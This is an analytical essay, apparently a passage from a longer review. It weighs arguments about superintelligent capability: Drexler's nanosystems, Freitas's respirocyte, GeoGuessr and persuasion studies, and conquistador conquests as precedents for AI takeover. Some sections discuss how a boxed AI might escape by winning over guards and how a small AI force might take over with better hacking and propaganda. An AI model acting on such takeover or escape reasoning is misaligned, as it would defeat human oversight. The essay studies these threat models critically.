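Drexler couldn't test any of these machines, so he tried to make his conclusions reliable in other ways. He chose designs he could analyse, even when better ones probably existed. His computers would work by sliding diamond rods that block one another or let one another pass. According to the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he used rods because they were easier to analyse in 1992 than electronics at that scale. When he was unsure, he assumed the worse case, for instance that a single hit of radiation would disable a whole machine.

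Chris Phoenix, a defender of Drexler who was research director at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, quotes two more of Drexler's rules in *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology*. According to Phoenix, Drexler rejected any device that needed a material stronger than those known or described by accepted physical models, and he aimed only to describe "lower bounds to the performance achievable".

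Later designs suggest that Drexler's figures left plenty of room for improvement. Four years after the book, he and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle analysed a computer that would give off 10,000 times less heat per operation, although their assumptions were less cautious. The book also sketches a manipulator arm with millions of atoms, and a later design for a similar machine has only 2,596. But these are all paper designs, so while they show that Drexler didn't pick the best numbers anyone could imagine, they don't show that anyone could reach the numbers he picked.

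*A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) reproduces the list of capabilities at the start of *Nanosystems*, whose figures are startling even though they are cautious. The list includes devices that each perform more than a million assembly operations a second, and the assembly of a kilogram of product in under 10,000 seconds (just under three hours). A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms. If each operation adds one atom, a single arm working at a million operations a second would need about 1.6 trillion years. Finishing in 10,000 seconds would take about 5 × 10^15 arms working at once. Rintamaki gives the arm in the book as 4 million atoms, so together they would weigh less than half a gram. The figures are therefore consistent with one another, but they assume that all these arms already exist, and someone would first have to make one.

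How much Drexler claimed about that first arm is a little unclear. In Open Philanthropy (2015), a record of a conversation with him, he describes the book as an argument for "in-principle feasibility". Elsewhere, in a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler*, he writes of exploring "the timeless implications of known physical law", as opposed to the time-bound consequences of what people do. Both descriptions are about physical possibility, but the list in *Nanosystems* is introduced as things that appear "both physically possible and practically realizable". Being practically realizable requires a route from existing tools to the finished machine. The book has a chapter on routes, but a route is much harder to establish by conservative calculation than the strength of a rod.

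### An artificial red blood cell

The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas used the method to design a "respirocyte", an artificial red blood cell one micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) across, and published the design in 1998. The supplement uses the design to estimate how far blood is from the physical limits on carrying oxygen.

Natural red cells carry oxygen on haemoglobin, a protein that picks it up in the lungs and releases it elsewhere in the body. In *Respirocytes*, Freitas (2002) replaces the haemoglobin with a pressure tank of flawless diamond or sapphire. He takes 100,000 atmospheres as a conservative working stress for such a material, about a fifth of the strength that Drexler had claimed for his own components. He fills the tank to only 1,000 atmospheres. A natural red cell stores oxygen at the equivalent of about half an atmosphere.

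Freitas calls this a hundredfold safety margin, and the supplement repeats the figure, but the margin is smaller than that. The 100,000 atmospheres is the stress that the wall material can bear, and the wall of a hollow sphere bears much more stress than the pressure of the gas inside it. With outer radius R and inner radius r, the average stress in the wall is

pressure × r² / (R² − r²).

Freitas gives the device 18 billion structural atoms. Even if all of them went into the outer wall, a diamond wall would be only about 35 nanometres thick, so the outer radius R is 500 nanometres and the inner radius r is about 465. The stress is then about 6,400 atmospheres and the safety margin is a factor of about fifteen. This is still comfortable, so the mistake doesn't change the conclusion, but it shows why someone should check even the safety margins.

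His best-known result is that respirocytes would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as red cells per unit volume. A red cell occupies about 90 cubic micrometres and holds about 1.1 billion oxygen molecules when full. A respirocyte would hold 1.5 billion in about half a cubic micrometre, or about 240 times as many per unit volume. But red cells normally release only a quarter of their oxygen, while a respirocyte could release all of it, so the ratio for oxygen actually delivered should be closer to 1,000. The figure of 236 seems to compare what the two can store, which would make it an underestimate of the respirocyte's advantage in delivery.

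Freitas estimates that a person could safely carry at most about 954 trillion respirocytes. Together they would hold 1.4 × 10^24 molecules of oxygen, or about 54 litres at ordinary pressure. A resting adult uses roughly a quarter of a litre a minute, so the supply would last about three and a half hours without a breath, close to Freitas's own figure of 3.8 hours.

Storing oxygen is the easy part. Without natural red cells, a cubic centimetre of simple tanks would run out in two minutes, and tanks that supplied oxygen without removing carbon dioxide would poison the patient. Freitas therefore adds a second gas tank, pumps, sensors, a computer and small power plants that run on sugar from the blood. The pumps are "sorting rotors" from *Nanosystems*, wheels with pockets that each catch one sort of molecule, and nobody had built one. He includes at least ten times as many of each component as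 the device needs, which protects well against random breakage but not against a rotor design that doesn't work, because then all the copies fail together.

Freitas specifies how many atoms the device needs and what they should form, but not how anyone would put them in place. His article assumes that people can already engineer machines of this size precisely, and it suggests, without a calculation, that this might happen 10 to 30 years after 2001. One of Drexler's arms, placing a million atoms a second, would take five hours to build a single respirocyte, and an ordinary medical dose contains more than five trillion. The supplement accepts that building them is "another matter entirely" and that the exact design might well fail. It makes the narrower claim that blood is far from the best possible way to carry oxygen. The calculation supports that claim fairly well, and the result is what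 one would expect of a trait that depends on a material no cell can make.

### Assumptions that err in the wrong direction

Whether an assumption is conservative depends on the claim it supports. An engineer calculating how much a bridge can safely carry assumes that the steel is weak. A demolition crew that needs a load certain to bring the bridge down has to assume that the steel is strong, because a load calculated for weak steel might not be enough.

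Freitas made a similar mistake in a later paper, where he estimated how fast self-copying machines, which could do enormous damage, might spread. He treated his result as an upper bound on their speed. But he had borrowed Drexler's assumption that one hit of radiation disables a machine, so he gave his machines heavy shielding, which made them slower to copy. The assumption was safe for Drexler, who wanted to show that machines could work even under bad conditions. But it makes Freitas's upper bound too low, because machines that tolerate a few hits need less shielding and could spread faster.

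Suppose, for example, that a machine has a mass of between 1 and 10 units and gathers material at between 1 and 5 units an hour. The quickest possible copy takes 12 minutes, if the machine is light and gathers fast, and the slowest takes 10 hours, if it is heavy and gathers slowly. Combining the heaviest machine with the fastest gathering gives 2 hours, but the true time could be shorter or longer than that.

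The supplement concedes the point about Freitas's paper and calls his result "more like a middling estimate". It says the true limit might be three hours or thirty days, a range of 240 to 1, but is "almost surely not three years". Freitas's paper doesn't rule out three years. Doing so would require repeating the calculation with every doubtful assumption chosen to make the machines slower.

Bounds can also fail through omission. A designer can make a pessimistic assumption only about a problem he has thought of, and overlooking a problem amounts to assuming it doesn't exist. Extending the method to other fields raises another difficulty. *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2014) applies it to agents like AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Such a model may show how a certain kind of design would behave, but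 nobody could build AIXI, so its performance isn't a lower bound on that of any real machine.

### Smalley's objection and later ones

The best-known critic of mechanosynthesis was Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering buckminsterfullerene, a molecule of sixty carbon atoms. In a 2001 article in *Scientific American*, he argued that a machine would need to hold about ten atoms at once to control a reaction, and that there isn't room for that many "fingers" in so small a space. He also argued that the atoms would stick to the fingers, so the machine couldn't release them.

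Drexler replied that his machines didn't need such fingers. According to Rintamaki, Drexler pointed to experiments in which people had already placed single atoms, and argued that a tip needs to control only about three atoms, not ten. Enzymes and ribosomes also join molecules without fingers. When the two men debated in print again in 2003, Smalley objected instead that enzymes work in water, and that chemistry in water can't produce materials such as steel or silicon crystal. Drexler answered that the first machines might work in liquid and later ones in a vacuum.

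Rintamaki thinks Drexler won. Drexler did win in the sense that Smalley claimed impossibility and didn't establish it. But manipulating a few atoms on a cold surface doesn't show that machines could perform a million such operations a second with hardly any errors, and the alarming forecasts depend on something like that.

A committee of the US National Academies reached a more cautious view in 2006, when it reviewed the federal nanotechnology programme. It didn't treat Smalley's critique as decisive, but it concluded that although theorists could calculate the performance of such manufacturing systems, nobody could yet reliably predict their speeds, error rates or efficiency. It favoured funding experiments that would connect the models to real systems. This conclusion damages Drexler's case more than it first appears to, because without a reliable prediction of the error rate, nobody can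 be sure that the published figure is conservative.

The physicist Richard Jones reached a similar position by different reasoning. In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, he finds no obvious errors or violations of physical law in *Nanosystems*, but still sees serious difficulties. He thinks engineers could instead apply the operating principles of cells in synthetic materials. In his book on the subject, he questions whether stiff machines could place atoms accurately enough despite the shaking caused by heat, and whether they could correct their mistakes. Rintamaki replies that *Nanosystems* deals with these points rigorously.

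The hardest thing to calculate is the chemistry at the tip, where bonds break and form. The computing time for the most trusted general method in quantum chemistry grows with roughly the seventh power of the system's size, so doubling the size makes the calculation take about 128 times as long. Chemists therefore use faster approximations, whose errors can exceed the small energy differences that decide how a reaction goes. Drexler's policy of choosing easy cases helps much less with the reactions needed to make gears and bearings than with the parts themselves, which a designer can make stiff and slow enough for simple models to apply.

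Defenders object to how critics use such difficulties. Phoenix argues that a scientist who can't find a specific error in the calculations should say "I don't know" and let engineers try. That is a fair answer to anyone who calls the machines impossible, but it gives no reason to expect them, and Phoenix accepts that scientists needn't endorse the proposal just because they can't refute it. Drexler also says that critics have misread him. According to a separate review by Open Philanthropy, he considers the popular description of building literally "atom by atom" inaccurate, and he does not propose a universal assembler that could make any possible object. The same review found little consensus on whether the technology is feasible or when it might arrive.

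In 2023 a physicist who writes as titotal examined "diamondoid bacteria", Yudkowsky's phrase for self-copying machines made of diamond-like material. The essay describes a small field that had plenty of theory but very few experiments, had largely stalled, and was very far from building such machines. Defenders can reply that hardly anyone tried. According to Rintamaki, US government funding went almost entirely to Smalley's version of nanotechnology, which was mostly small-scale chemistry, and many scientists derided Drexler's version as pseudoscience. Thirty years without results is weaker evidence against an idea when few people have worked on it, but it still isn't evidence for the idea, and it leaves an AI with little existing research to build on.

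Freitas and Merkle, among the most committed researchers, defend designing machines that nobody can yet build. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) argues that people who can't think systematically about a machine will take longer to make it, but it also warns against confusing "mere glimpses of the summit with proximity to that goal".

### What people have built

Rintamaki divides the path to Drexler's technology into five steps. The first is to cause chemical reactions by mechanical positioning, which is called mechanosynthesis. The next steps are to build a three-dimensional structure that way, then a motor, then an assembler, and finally an object large enough to see. He considers the first step done. In 1990 IBM researchers spelled the company's name with 35 xenon atoms on nickel, at 4 degrees above absolute zero. The atoms only rested on the surface, so the experiment involved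 little chemistry. In 2003 a Japanese group used the tip of an atomic force microscope, which senses a surface by touch, to remove single silicon atoms from a silicon crystal and put others back, at 78 degrees above absolute zero. Rintamaki counts this among the most important experiments in the field because he thinks it showed that Drexler's version of mechanosynthesis was possible.

Progress since then has been slow on diamond and better on flat surfaces. In 2008 Freitas and Merkle published a theoretical set of tools for building diamond by mechanosynthesis, and Rintamaki knew of no published experiment that directly followed it up. In 2016 a Dutch group made a rewritable memory of about a kilobyte by moving chlorine atoms on copper, and used it to store part of Feynman's lecture. In 2025 the Australian company Silicon Quantum Computing reported an eleven-qubit processor based on phosphorus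 atoms embedded in silicon. Its engineers use a microscope tip to strip hydrogen from chosen spots on the surface, and ordinary chemistry then attaches the phosphorus there. Both are useful devices that depend on atomic precision, and Smalley's argument might have led people to doubt that such devices could be made. But they are flat patterns that a large, slow machine makes one at a time, and nobody has publicly demonstrated an assembler.

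Protein design has moved much faster. Designers now use AI systems to propose new protein shapes and matching amino-acid sequences, then test the candidates in the laboratory. David Baker of the University of Washington shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for computational protein design. In 2025 his group reported enzymes, designed from scratch, that split a simple test molecule with a kcat/KM of up to about 2 × 10^5 litres per mole per second. That is roughly the average for natural enzymes, though the group had chosen an easy reaction. The diffusion limit is at least 450 times higher.

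These results support Drexler's 1981 claim that people would learn to design proteins to order and could use them as a first set of molecular tools. The last chapter of *Nanosystems* describes a route that starts with assembling large molecular blocks in liquid and reaches diamondoid materials in an inert environment near the end. Protein designers are working close to the start of that route. Jones would also have expected their success, since the machines that work are soft, wet and closely resemble those in cells.

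AI may not speed up the later stages by as much. The systems that design proteins learned from a public archive of more than a hundred thousand structures that laboratories had measured over half a century. No comparable archive exists for reactions at a diamond tip, and a system trained on approximate simulations instead would learn their errors too. A superintelligence might find a better approximation, or a class of reactions simple enough not to need one. But protein design is a field rich in data, so its recent successes are poor evidence of how quickly anyone could master a field with almost none.

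## What human ability shows

Organisms and calculations suggest what a very good designer could make. Writers usually compare minds to judge how far a designer could surpass people. Some infer from the gap between chimpanzees and humans that a similar gap could exist above humans. Others treat the most gifted people as a lower bound, reasoning that a superintelligence should be able to do anything that some human brain already does.

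### From chimpanzees to people

Chimpanzees and humans share an ancestor that lived roughly six or seven million years ago. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts. Yet chimpanzees fish for termites with sticks, while people have walked on the Moon. So a change in brains that is fairly small by evolutionary standards can go with an enormous change in what a species can do. That makes it harder to believe that human intelligence is the highest possible. But the comparison only shows a gap below us. It doesn't show that anything could be as far above people as people are above chimpanzees.

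Sceptics reply that the step from chimpanzee to human may have been a one-time gain. The blogger Scott Alexander gives their argument in *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2025). People can't build starships, but they can tell stories about them, whereas no chimpanzee could have imagined a helicopter. So a much smarter being might only do things that people have already imagined. Another version is that a person with enough paper and patience can carry out any step-by-step computation, which no chimpanzee can, so people may already have crossed the only threshold there is.

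Neither version rules out much. Someone who carries out one operation a second needs more than thirty years for a billion operations, and a phone needs less than a second. A difference that large matters in practice even if it involves no new kind of thinking. Stories usually describe the result but not the method. People imagined flying for thousands of years without imagining a jet engine. Anyone trying to guard against a superintelligence would need to anticipate its methods.

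Another objection is that individual intelligence had little to do with the gap between humans and chimpanzees. *Limits to Learning*, an online essay that draws on Joseph Henrich's 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*, argues that "the difference in individual intelligence between chimpanzees and humans is small to none". On this view, people are exceptional imitators, so each generation starts with what earlier ones discovered. Counting to a hundred seems easy only because somebody else worked out how. The Romans, who were no less intelligent than modern Europeans, used clumsy numerals for centuries and never invented the system that children now learn at school. Members of many Arctic expeditions starved because they didn't know what the Inuit knew about shelter, clothing and hunting.

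Culture surely explains a large part of the gap, but the claim about individuals is too strong. According to the essay itself, evolution has adapted human brains to absorb culture quickly, and that is a difference between individual brains. Chimpanzees raised in human homes hear the same speech as children, yet none has come close to a child's command of language.

If culture is what matters, AI may also be well placed to benefit from it. Language models train on far more text than anyone could read, and a developer can copy what one model has learned to thousands of machines. The essay is more convincing about knowledge that nobody has written down yet, because the data needed to discover it is often scarce. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, overtook centuries of human play within days, but it could produce as much data as it needed by playing against itself. Most fields have no such supply, and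 some, like chemistry at a diamond tip, have almost no data at all.

### The most gifted people as a lower bound

Exceptional people are firmer evidence than an imagined gap in ability, because they exist. The 2025 post *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low* offers five such people as examples to readers who doubt that a superintelligence could do anything very strange. It argues that people already do things that look like magic but are well within the laws of physics. Commenters objected to something in nearly every example.

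Trevor Rainbolt plays GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess the location of a Google Street View scene. In one video he names Indonesia from a photo of blue sky and Jordan from a patch of pavement. The artist Stephen Wiltshire drew New York on a sheet nineteen feet long after twenty minutes in a helicopter, and according to the post he got the number of floors and windows right in every building. Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, has played ten people at once blindfolded.

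The Rainbolt video collects his best moments, and a commenter recommends his second channel as more typical. To learn how well he recognizes blue skies, we would have to count his wrong guesses too. In one clip, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr*, he attributes a guess to luck. He also credits deliberate practice, and the same commenter thinks dozens of players are better than he is. Blindfold chess probably impresses outsiders more than it should, since strong players picture positions many moves ahead in every game. Wiltshire's drawing is harder to dismiss, but a camera could have recorded the same details. These cases show how far a human brain can go in one narrow field, often after years of practice.

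The post's other two cases have more to do with whether people could control an AI. Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán ran a drug empire from prison, and the author takes this as a warning against "boxing", or isolating an AI from the outside world. But one commenter quotes an account in which Guzmán's brother Arturo ran the business while associates brought in suitcases of cash to bribe the prison staff. Guzmán had the money and a loyal organization before he went to prison, whereas a boxed AI would start with neither. The author agrees about the money but doubts that it makes much difference. Another commenter gives a better example, the Russian revolutionary Sergey Nechayev, who never escaped but won over enough of his guards to make contact with a terrorist group outside.

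Chris Voss, an FBI negotiator, persuaded two armed bank robbers to surrender, using only a phone. One writer infers that an AI might well make a hostile person cooperative within minutes. A commenter suspects that robbers usually do best to surrender once the police have surrounded them and won't let them escape in exchange for hostages. If so, Voss persuaded the robbers to act in their own interest, which took skill but is much easier than persuading a guard to act against his.

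Even if all five feats were as impressive as they look, no single person performs them all. One commenter argues that readers must either name a human ability that AI can never reach or accept that AI can become immensely powerful, because it would have every such ability at once. Another replies that this assumes most of the conclusion, and asks for an example of a very smart person who has acquired several of these abilities. The lack of such a person is weak evidence about software. People specialize largely because they have limited time to learn, while a computer can store both a chess program and a map-reading program without making either worse. But collecting abilities doesn't achieve much by itself, since anyone with a camera and a chess program can already match two of the feats without becoming powerful.

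An AI would gain more from abilities that work together, but these don't always develop together. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 AI models on 282 tasks in Street View scenes. Some tasks mainly required recognizing a place, and others required moving around and finding things. A model's skill at one kind of task was only weakly related to its skill at the other. For example, GPT-5.4 came third on one set of location tasks but tied for eighteenth at finding objects.

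Another commenter observes that companies and governments already combine the talents of many people. The reply is that they can hire a brilliant person for at most sixteen hours a day, whereas an AI with the same skills could run as a thousand copies. This would be an advantage even if no copy were better than the best human.

### Guessing where a photograph was taken

Alexander became interested in GeoGuessr because the writer Kelsey Piper claimed that OpenAI's o3 model had correctly identified Marina State Beach in Monterey, California, from a photo she showed it. Some people suspected that o3 had cheated, so Alexander ran his own test, using one Street View scene and old photos of his own that were not online. He took screenshots of them to remove hidden location data and flipped them left to right to make them harder to match. He also gave o3 a long set of instructions that Piper had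 written, including one to keep considering two hypotheses until the end.

| Picture | True location | o3's first answer |
|---|---|---|
| A flat, featureless plain | Texas–New Mexico border | The right region, then a point about 110 miles off |
| Rocks and the flag of an imaginary country | Near Gorak Shep, Nepal | Just north-east of Gorak Shep, give or take 8 km |
| A student's room | Sonoma State University, California | Ohio State University, offered as a typical example |
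| A close-up of a lawn | Westland, Michigan | The Pacific Northwest |
| A close-up of brown river water | The Mekong in Thailand | The Ganges, with the Mekong fourth |
| A house | Westland, Michigan | Richfield, Minnesota |

o3's failures were uneven. It put the student's room in the wrong state but correctly dated the picture to between 2000 and 2007; Alexander took it in about 2005. When he told o3 that the river photo was from 2008, it made the Mekong its first guess but chose a stretch more than a thousand miles from the right one. It did worse on the detailed photo of the house than on the empty plain.

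Alexander wrote that watching o3 play was the first time he had felt like the chimpanzee staring at the helicopter, but he mostly concluded that the comparison didn't fit. The model seemed to use cues that people can understand, such as vegetation, sky colour and rock type, and it failed on pictures that were impossible to place. He found this slightly reassuring, though he wondered whether every feat comes to seem ordinary once it has happened.

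Sam Patterson, a GeoGuessr player just below the top division, narrowly lost to o3 over five rounds. According to Willison, in *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player*, Patterson guessed better in three rounds, but o3 won the other two by larger margins. Alexander thought the pictures were too easy to separate the best players, since about half included signs with place names. Patterson also hadn't used Piper's instructions.

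Readers then tested o3 on their own photos. The most thorough reader used ten, and o3's errors ranged from zero to 10,500 kilometres, with a median of about 255. It identified a resort in Costa Rica exactly but placed a photo of central Illinois in Japan. The reader concluded that o3 did best at tourist destinations, where people take a lot of pictures. That fits Alexander's results, since the trail near Gorak Shep leads to Everest Base Camp and few tourists photograph houses in Westland. Another reader suggested that o3 had recognised the place from the flag, because Everest is where people plant flags. Alexander doubted this, since o3's reasoning was about the trail and not the camp.

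OpenAI had probably trained o3 on tasks like this one, because their answers are hard to find and easy to check. If so, the result is weak evidence of general intelligence. But earlier models such as GPT-4o, which had probably received less of that training, did almost as well on one set of test pictures.

Alexander's conclusion about cues needs some care because it draws partly on the model's own explanations. In *GeoRC*, Talreja, Diao and colleagues (2026) asked three expert players to explain their guesses for 500 scenes and compared their reasons with those of AI models. The experts' reasons scored 57 out of 100 for agreement with one another, while the best model's reasons scored 44 for agreement with the experts'. A language model that knew the location but had never seen the picture scored 18 by inventing plausible clues. The researchers found that models tend to jump to an answer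 and then look for reasons to support it. So o3's explanation about sand and sky doesn't show how it found the beach. Its failure on the lawn is better evidence for Alexander's view, because it suggests that the model needs information a person could also look for.

### Newer models against the best players

Since then the best models have come close to the best players, and may have passed them on some kinds of pictures. In the test by Talreja and colleagues, the 2025 world champion, Radu Casapu, named the right country 97 per cent of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 91 per cent of the time, slightly more often than one of the other two experts. Casapu told Georgia Tech (2026) that perhaps only a handful of players can still outperform some of the top models.

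Mao and colleagues tested models on 42 rounds from the finals of the 2023 and 2024 world championships. The better finalist in each round averaged 4,770 points out of 5,000, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352. Players had one minute and clicked on a map, while models could take up to forty steps but had to state coordinates without a map. Counting only the better of the two finalists' guesses inflates the human average. Many models lost points by failing to answer, even though any guess scores higher than none.

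Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports a stronger result. Claude Mythos Preview had a median error of 37 kilometres on 6,000 photos from Flickr. The median for GeoGuessr players in the top 0.01 per cent was 151 kilometres (Haas 2024, *PIGEON*), but they were looking at Street View scenes, which often show ordinary roads. If models do best at places that people often photograph, Flickr photos probably suit them better, so some of the fourfold lead may come from the choice of pictures. However, the players could turn and move around, while the model saw only a single image.

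Newer models are not better at locating every photo. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, describes a test by the research group Bellingcat with a photo of a Dutch beach. Most older models had at least named the Netherlands, but two versions of GPT-5 chose France.

GeoGuessr couldn't reveal an enormous gap above the best players even if there were one. The company doesn't publish its scoring rule, but Mao and colleagues use a formula that other researchers and players have worked out:

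score = 5000 × e^(−10d/14,917),

where d is the distance from the true location in kilometres. An error of 70 kilometres earns about 4,770 points and an error of one kilometre earns 4,997. The finalists' better guesses already collect 95 per cent of the maximum, so no rival could beat them by more than about 230 points a round. Measured in kilometres, there is more headroom, but only where the picture contains enough information. A close-up of grass may not.

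### Headroom in games

In noughts and crosses there is no headroom at all, because a careful child can already play perfectly and force a draw. Chess has a great deal. In 2017 AlphaZero, which Yudkowsky cites for its success at Go, also beat Stockfish, the leading chess program, after less than a day of training. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* puts AlphaZero's rating at about 3,500 on the Elo scale, compared with about 2,500 for a grandmaster. On that scale, a player whose rating is D points lower can expect to score

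1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

of the available points. With D = 1,000 that is 0.3 per cent, or one draw in about 160 games. Carlsen's highest rating was 2,882, which would give him about 2.8 per cent. These figures are rough, since people and programs seldom play one another in rated games, but they leave no doubt that AlphaZero was far above the best humans.

AlphaZero still lost 24 of 1,200 games against Stockfish, and the essay estimates that a grandmaster would reliably beat it if it started without its queen. That may underrate AlphaZero, because programs trained specifically to play without a queen have since beaten strong players in fast games. But skill can't overcome a large enough handicap. For example, a player with only a king can't win.

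AlphaZero also rediscovered openings that people had played for hundreds of years, and experts can follow most of its moves. The essay takes this as a sign that a superintelligence would do familiar things better, much as Alexander concluded about o3. A commenter objects that the lesson depends on how many possibilities a game allows, and is different for Go, which allows far more than chess. If the room to surpass people grows with the number of possible strategies, there should be even more of it in the real world. But AlphaZero surpassed people by so much because it could play itself at great speed, which most real tasks don't allow.

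### Persuasion

Persuasion is closer to what people fear from a superintelligence. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a revised version of the study they released in June as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations.

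In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. They weren't told which they were talking to. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared each group's change in agreement with the change after a chat with an AI about a neutral topic.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
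|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a £1,000 prize. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. Coaching may have helped a little, but the improvement could have been due to chance. (The last row compares the coached debaters with the AI in the second experiment only.) The best individual, a coached debater, moved people by an estimated 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared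 with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of humans.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21 pence.

Most of AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, this number predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. So the study shows that AI is better than experts at persuading people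 by text, but not that it has found better arguments.

Reading time probably limits how far the advantage could grow by adding more claims. Six or seven AI replies contain about 1,900 words, which take an adult roughly eight minutes to read. Tripling the number of claims added about four points. If another tripling added the same again, and the text grew in proportion, people would have to read for about 24 minutes. A more persuasive system would therefore soon have to choose its claims better, and no one has measured how much that could add.

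The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. A new donation test after about four and a half months showed no lasting effect from AI or human persuaders. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers about policies, with at most £1 at stake. A prison guard deciding whether to break the rules has far more to lose. The study also didn't compare AI with negotiators like Voss.

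## Conquests as precedents

Ruling people takes much more than beating them at chess or even persuading them. No experiment has measured how large an advantage a small group needs to take over a society, so some writers look to history. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, argued that three expeditions of the early sixteenth century overcame far larger societies with only modest advantages. He was then at AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI.

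Kokotajlo was answering people who thought that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. An earlier post, Kokotajlo (2019), recounts conversations in which they raised this objection. If they are right, an AI would have to start with the resources of a superpower or grow much faster than everyone else, so one confined to a single laboratory is not much of a threat. A related argument is that China is far more capable than any individual yet can't conquer the world, so an AI would have to be vastly more capable than the most powerful person to do it.

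### Three expeditions

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, and more than 200,000 lived in its island capital, Tenochtitlan. Cortés gathered allies on the way, entered the city as a guest, took the emperor Montezuma hostage and ruled through him for several months. His expedition was illegal, and the Spanish governor of Cuba sent a force twice as large to arrest him. Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors. While he was away, the men he had left in the capital massacred nobles at a festival, and the city rebelled. In the summer of 1520 the Spaniards fought their way out with heavy losses. They returned in May 1521 with a huge allied army and 13 boats for fighting on the lake, and took the city that August.

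In 1532, Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire, which was larger still, with 168 soldiers. The emperor Atahualpa, who had just beaten his brother in a civil war, agreed to meet him. Pizarro ambushed him, killed his attendants and gave orders through him for months before having him killed. The Spaniards then ruled through a puppet emperor, Manco Inca, who later rebelled and wiped out four columns of reinforcements but couldn't retake the capital. The Spaniards didn't fully control the region until 1572.

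Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, had more help from home, but he usually had only about a thousand European soldiers. Between 1506 and 1513 he seized ports around the Indian Ocean, which carried most of the world's trade. Some of his opponents had more cannons and gunpowder than he did.

Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world quickly, even if it has few resources, knows little about the place and is divided. Pizarro's men fought a civil war with one another during the conquest. He thinks such a force needs technology and cunning that are "better but not that much better", and he attributes the cunning mostly to experience. The Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, and Pizarro talked to Cortés before he set out, whereas the Incas had never heard of the Aztecs' defeat. An AI might therefore need only somewhat better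 military software, hacking and propaganda, without swarms of self-copying machines. Kokotajlo says the cases are suggestive but prove nothing about AI.

### How modest the advantages were

The Aztecs had no steel, horses, guns or ocean-going ships. The historian Camilla Townsend attributes the gap in technology to farming having started later in the Americas, which left Europe and Asia with a lead of thousands of years, and that is hard to call modest. Kokotajlo read more history after his post and wrote up his conclusions in *Predictions questions about conquistadors*. He ranked horses as the Spaniards' most important technology, followed by steel armour, steel weapons and guns. He thought the boats on the lake might also have been necessary for victory. The Aztecs learned quickly from lost battles, but they never quite mastered the pike, which he considers their best chance of stopping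 the cavalry.

He calls the advantages "modest" because they would look modest on an inventory, but he accepts that they were large judging by the results. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk and discussion from June 2020, Kokotajlo says that he would have guessed from a list of the Spaniards' equipment that they could beat a force ten times their size. They defeated empires about ten thousand times larger. This is a useful warning to anyone who isn't worried by slightly better drones. But it shows that people can badly misjudge an advantage, not that a small advantage is enough.

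Many of the Spaniards gave up metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. They came close to being wiped out several times, and superior equipment doesn't explain how they survived. Kokotajlo credits their diplomacy, while his critics point to smallpox.

### Disease

People in the Americas had no immunity to smallpox and several other diseases Europeans brought. Matthew Barnett, one of the readers who raised this, argued that disease was the main cause of the Spanish victories. An epidemic had killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and Pizarro exploited the civil war over the succession that followed. Barnett also pointed out that Europeans conquered most of Africa only in the late nineteenth century. Africans already had some immunity to the diseases Europeans carried, and malaria killed many Europeans until they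 had quinine.

Kokotajlo replied that disease had nothing to do with Afonso's success. He added that even if disease had cut the American empires' strength by 90 per cent, they would still have been about a thousand times stronger than the invaders. Barnett answered that a society that loses 90 per cent of its people keeps less than a tenth of its strength, because its chain of command collapses.

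The first epidemics probably killed nearer to half the population, but the exact share matters less than this exchange suggests. If the conquerors won by getting local people to obey and join them, as Kokotajlo believes, the important question is whether the epidemics made people more willing to do so, which can't be determined from a death toll.

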